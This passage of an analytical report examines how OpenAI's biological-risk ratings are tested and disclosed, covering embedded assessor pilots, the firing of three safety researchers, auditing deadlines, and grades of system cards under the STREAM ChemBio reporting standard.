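Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

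That committee has some power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. The dates and reasons are not public, so it is unclear whether biology played any part. A biology tester who found a serious problem four days before a launch would benefit greatly from direct access to people who can request a delay.

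Critics objected that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

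OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These are fair points about a pilot, but they don't give assessors the kind of access an employee has, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz reasonably welcomed the programme but still called it a failure to meet the commitment.

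Conversations with staff would be especially useful in biology, because testers can't learn from test scores why OpenAI set a threshold at 0.60 rather than 0.50, or how much the experts it surveyed disagreed. The people who ran the survey could answer both questions in a few minutes.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits on talking to staff drew more attention because of a dispute the month before. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

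The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

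Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. Neither side has tied the dispute to a biological rating. The dispute matters for outside testing because assessors rely on employees to tell them what to look for, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives employees some protection, but it also lets the company decide who the assessors hear from first.

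### Who pays the testers

OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and desks.

Making payment independent of the results removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but testers who want to examine the next model still need OpenAI to invite them back. This is true even of testers who accept no money from OpenAI, and they must also find funding elsewhere. An article in Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient. It proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. Such a fund would make testers less dependent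 on any one company's money, but it wouldn't guarantee them access to a model, which only the company that owns it can give.

### Will auditors examine the ratings?

Unlike a tester such as SecureBio, an auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice the voluntary White House accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what they should check. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also presented its embedded assessments as a way of meeting the accord.

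Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to have such audits.

Any audit of whether OpenAI follows its own framework should cover the biological ratings, since the framework requires them. Auditors could confirm that OpenAI ran the tests it described, set the thresholds before seeing the scores, and gave the Safety Advisory Group the full results. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, such an audit could have caught this.

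An audit of this kind would help much less in deciding whether a rating is correct. The framework requires a holistic judgement and doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass, so an auditor could find that OpenAI had followed every rule and still have no view on whether GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical. Judging that would require biologists, access to a helpful-only model and the freedom to reject OpenAI's tests. But an ordinary auditor could settle one narrower dispute by inspecting the "internal pre-registered thresholds" that OpenAI told METR it had but wouldn't share.

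## How much the system cards disclose

Anyone without access to OpenAI's models or staff has to judge a rating from the system card. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that lists 28 things a company should disclose about its biological and chemical tests so that outsiders can check its conclusions.

Six of the eight authors work at METR, SecureBio or the research organisation GovAI. One is Luca Righetti, who criticised OpenAI's o1 tests and in 2024 drew up a checklist that the standard builds on. Another 23 experts, including some from AI companies, commented on drafts. METR and SecureBio also test OpenAI's models, so they know what a company can realistically report. But they depend on the goodwill of companies that the standard helps others to judge.

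### What STREAM asks for

The standard covers question sets and similar benchmarks, and leaves out uplift trials and open-ended probing by experts. Its criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which threat it relates to, which scores would matter, and an example question |
| Construction and marking | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
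| Running the model | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Results | 3 | The scores, their margin of error, and the effect of changing the conditions |
| Human baseline | 5 | Who took the test, under what conditions and how they did, or why nobody took it |
| Interpretation | 5 | How the results led to the rating, what would have changed it, what the company expects next, how long its staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed |

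A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each one where it gives only a specified minimum. Some criteria are alternatives, such as the three for human markers and the three for automated ones, so only 23 of the 28 apply to a short-answer test with a human baseline. Details published only in a separate paper don't count.

McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows proper independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. This standard is very demanding, since a report would fail just by leaving out how its experts were recruited. A perfect score wouldn't mean that the tests were good or the model was safe, but disclosure helps outsiders find bad tests. For example, OpenAI gave enough detail about its protein-binding test for a reader to work out that its models did worse than someone naming one protein at random.

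### Published grades

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. They counted the criteria that each test at least partly met:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long written questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
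| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI did about as well as Anthropic and much better than Google DeepMind, but even its ProtocolQA entry left out nearly half of what the standard requires. All three graders had helped to write the standard, and the reports came out before it existed. To limit their bias, the graders recorded a reason for each mark and let the companies object before finalising the results. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the company had run the model, or an explanation of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

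The virology results depended heavily on the test format. On the single-answer version in the o3 card, o3 and o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. With SecureBio's all-or-nothing scoring, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its preferred format only after the card came out. The misleading result was therefore hard to avoid at the time, though OpenAI could have added a note later.

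This grading covers a card from April 2025, and OpenAI has published many since. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that would link written reports to data from the test runs and continuously track public reporting. This would suit OpenAI because it releases models often.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a broader and more recent grading. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, which included OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI received a C overall, second to Anthropic's C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, from December 2025. Its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but this crossed a grade boundary.

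OpenAI's grade for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers biological testing, fell from B to C+. The institute still ranked it first in that area for the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. The reviewers mainly complained that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. They also noted that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which they knew because OpenAI, unlike its rivals, had disclosed it.

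The index is a poor measure of biological disclosure because the C+ also covers cybersecurity, other dangerous capabilities and rewards for finding security flaws, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each subject. The Future of Life Institute also can't verify most of what companies tell it. For example, it records that OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that it had used in its final tests. If so, OpenAI has dealt with the old complaint about testing near-final versions, at least for that model.

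### One test in the GPT-5.6 card

Neither grading covers the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, but anyone can apply STREAM to it. TroubleshootingBench is a good example because OpenAI built it, keeps the questions private and is the only source of the human scores. The main criteria would give its description of the test roughly these marks:

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI gives | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
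| The capability and the threat | Laboratory troubleshooting, as an obstacle for novices making a known threat | 1 |
| The meaning of a score | A threshold of 36.4%, but not when OpenAI set it | ½ |
| An example question and answer | One kind of error, but no question | 0 |
| The number of questions | 156, based on 52 protocols | 1 |
| The format and scoring | Short answers, but no scoring rule | ½ |
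| The markers (three criteria) | Nothing | 0 |
| The human experts | 12 people with PhDs, but not their fields or how OpenAI recruited them | ½ at most |
| The experts' scores | The 80th percentile only | ½ |
| The experts' working conditions | Nothing | 0 |

The last gap is probably the most serious, because experts who had five minutes per question and no internet would set a much lower threshold than experts who had an hour and a library. OpenAI also doesn't say how many questions each person answered. If an expert scored 36.4% on all 156 questions, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. If they answered only 39, it would be about 15 points. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the threshold by 11.6 points, which is more than the first margin of error but less than the second.

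It also matters who marked the answers, because marking short answers requires judgement. OpenAI used a model to mark some of the tests in its o3 card, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated markers can favour answers from related models. If an OpenAI model marked both the experts' answers and Sol's, readers would want to know whether human biologists had checked a sample of its marks.

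The July text also doesn't show how much refusals affect Sol's score. It gives a single figure of 48.0%, whereas GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test rose by 15 points when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The difference may be smaller for Sol.

Filling in these gaps would be unlikely to bring Sol's rating below High. The gaps matter more for a borderline model such as GPT-5, which scored 36.4%, only 3.6 points below the threshold. Anyone citing that result to support OpenAI's later view that GPT-5 was below High would need to know how reliable the score is.

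### What OpenAI has reason to withhold

Companies have two good reasons to withhold details of biological tests. Some details could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by remembering the answers. The second risk is particularly serious for TroubleshootingBench, which is useful mainly because its protocols aren't online. However, these reasons cover only some of what STREAM asks for:

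| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | Could it spoil the test? |
|---|---|---|
| An example question | Sometimes, unless redacted | Slightly |
| Methods used to get past refusals | Yes | No |
| Scores by topic or stage of an attack | Possibly | No |
| Whether a person or a model marked the answers | No | No |
| The experts' fields, time and tools | No | No |
| The margin of error | No | No |
| How many tests a model must pass to be High | No | No |

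STREAM allows for sensitive material. A company can redact the dangerous parts of a question and still show how hard it is, as OpenAI did in its 2024 GPT-4 study. If a detail is too sensitive even for that, the company can show it to an independent body, such as one of the government institutes, and publish that body's confirmation without losing marks. OpenAI already shares sensitive material with both institutes, so this would require few new arrangements.

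Publishing only one question would also pose little risk to the test, because one question is 0.6% of TroubleshootingBench and OpenAI could leave it out of later scores. Retired tests have no scores left to protect, so OpenAI could publish several tasks from the protein-binding test, subject to the data owner's rights, and let outside biologists judge what the test had measured.

Commercial secrecy is a third possible reason. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out how they prompted a model and what software they connected to it because this information is valuable to rivals. That is plausible for a complex agent, but it wouldn't explain leaving out how many hours 12 biologists spent on a test.

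OpenAI therefore has the least justification for leaving out the details about people and statistics, which would take only a few sentences. A rule for combining the tests would be harder to disclose, because OpenAI makes a holistic judgement and may have no fixed rule. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which the company could revise later. But OpenAI refused to show its pre-registered thresholds even to METR, which was working under a nondisclosure agreement, so fear of helping attackers doesn't explain the refusal.

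### Models without a card of their own

OpenAI sells "pro" versions of some of its models, which use more computing to make several attempts at each question in parallel. It released o3-pro without a separate system card. OpenAI said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card covered its safety. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

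The dispute returned in 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of releasing its most capable model, GPT-5.4 Pro, without publishing safety tests for it. A reader replied that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to be GPT-5.4 Thinking run differently, and that OpenAI had already explained its approach to such versions. The critics apologised for missing this and corrected their post, conceding that "system" was more accurate than "model", but they stood by their recommendations.

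OpenAI's earlier practice partly supports them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI treated the ordinary model's results as a good guide to the pro version and didn't repeat most of the safety tests. It made an exception for biology because GPT-5 was close to High and parallel attempts can raise scores. The US institute had seen a similar effect with o1 on the cloning questions.

GPT-5.4 Thinking was already rated High, so a better score from the pro version could have changed the rating only by raising it to Critical. That would have been a reasonable ground for skipping the tests, and the card could have explained it in one sentence. The risk that the pro version would reach Critical was probably small. OpenAI later published scores for GPT-5.5 Pro on two of its tests for Critical, and they were close to those of the ordinary GPT-5.5.

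California law now requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York and Illinois laws have similar provisions. OpenAI could therefore break the law if it published a system card weeks after releasing such a model, unless it had already published the summaries elsewhere. It is less clear whether running the same model several times in parallel counts as a substantial modification. The laws require only summaries, so a company could comply and still score badly on STREAM.

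### What has improved

OpenAI has fixed one of the main faults that Reed and colleagues found. In 2025, they noted that OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal, and urged it to share them. The 2026 cards give a threshold for every High and Critical test and usually explain where it came from. OpenAI has also explained why it retired two of its tests for Critical, and it disclosed the leaked hint even though this was embarrassing.

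The virology entry is also better than in the o3 card, mainly because OpenAI now uses SecureBio's scoring. For each test for High, the GPT-5.6 card also shows how scores change with the model's reasoning effort, so readers can see whether a low score might rise with more computing. OpenAI warns that its chart for the tacit-knowledge test understates GPT-5.4's ability, because the model scored 65%, or 83.8% if refusals are counted as correct.

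OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site also makes the documents easier to find by bringing together the company's system cards, addenda and updates. In autumn 2026, it had separate entries for post-release changes to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI had also promised to keep results on an earlier site, the safety evaluations hub, up to date after launch. But Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* listed the hub's subjects as false answers, harmful content, instruction-following and jailbreaks, and did not mention biological tests.

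The GPT-5.6 card has a change log, and OpenAI dates later additions to it. For example, OpenAI corrected some charts on 27 June, the day after the limited release. The dates make it easier to see what readers knew at launch.

Comparisons between cards are still difficult. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions of them, and may differ from the scores it published when those models were released. The warning is useful, but readers can't tell whether a score changed because of the model, the questions or the marking. SecureBio reports which of two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 it used for its question sets and how much reasoning it allowed the model. OpenAI could add a line under each comparison table giving the same details for every score.
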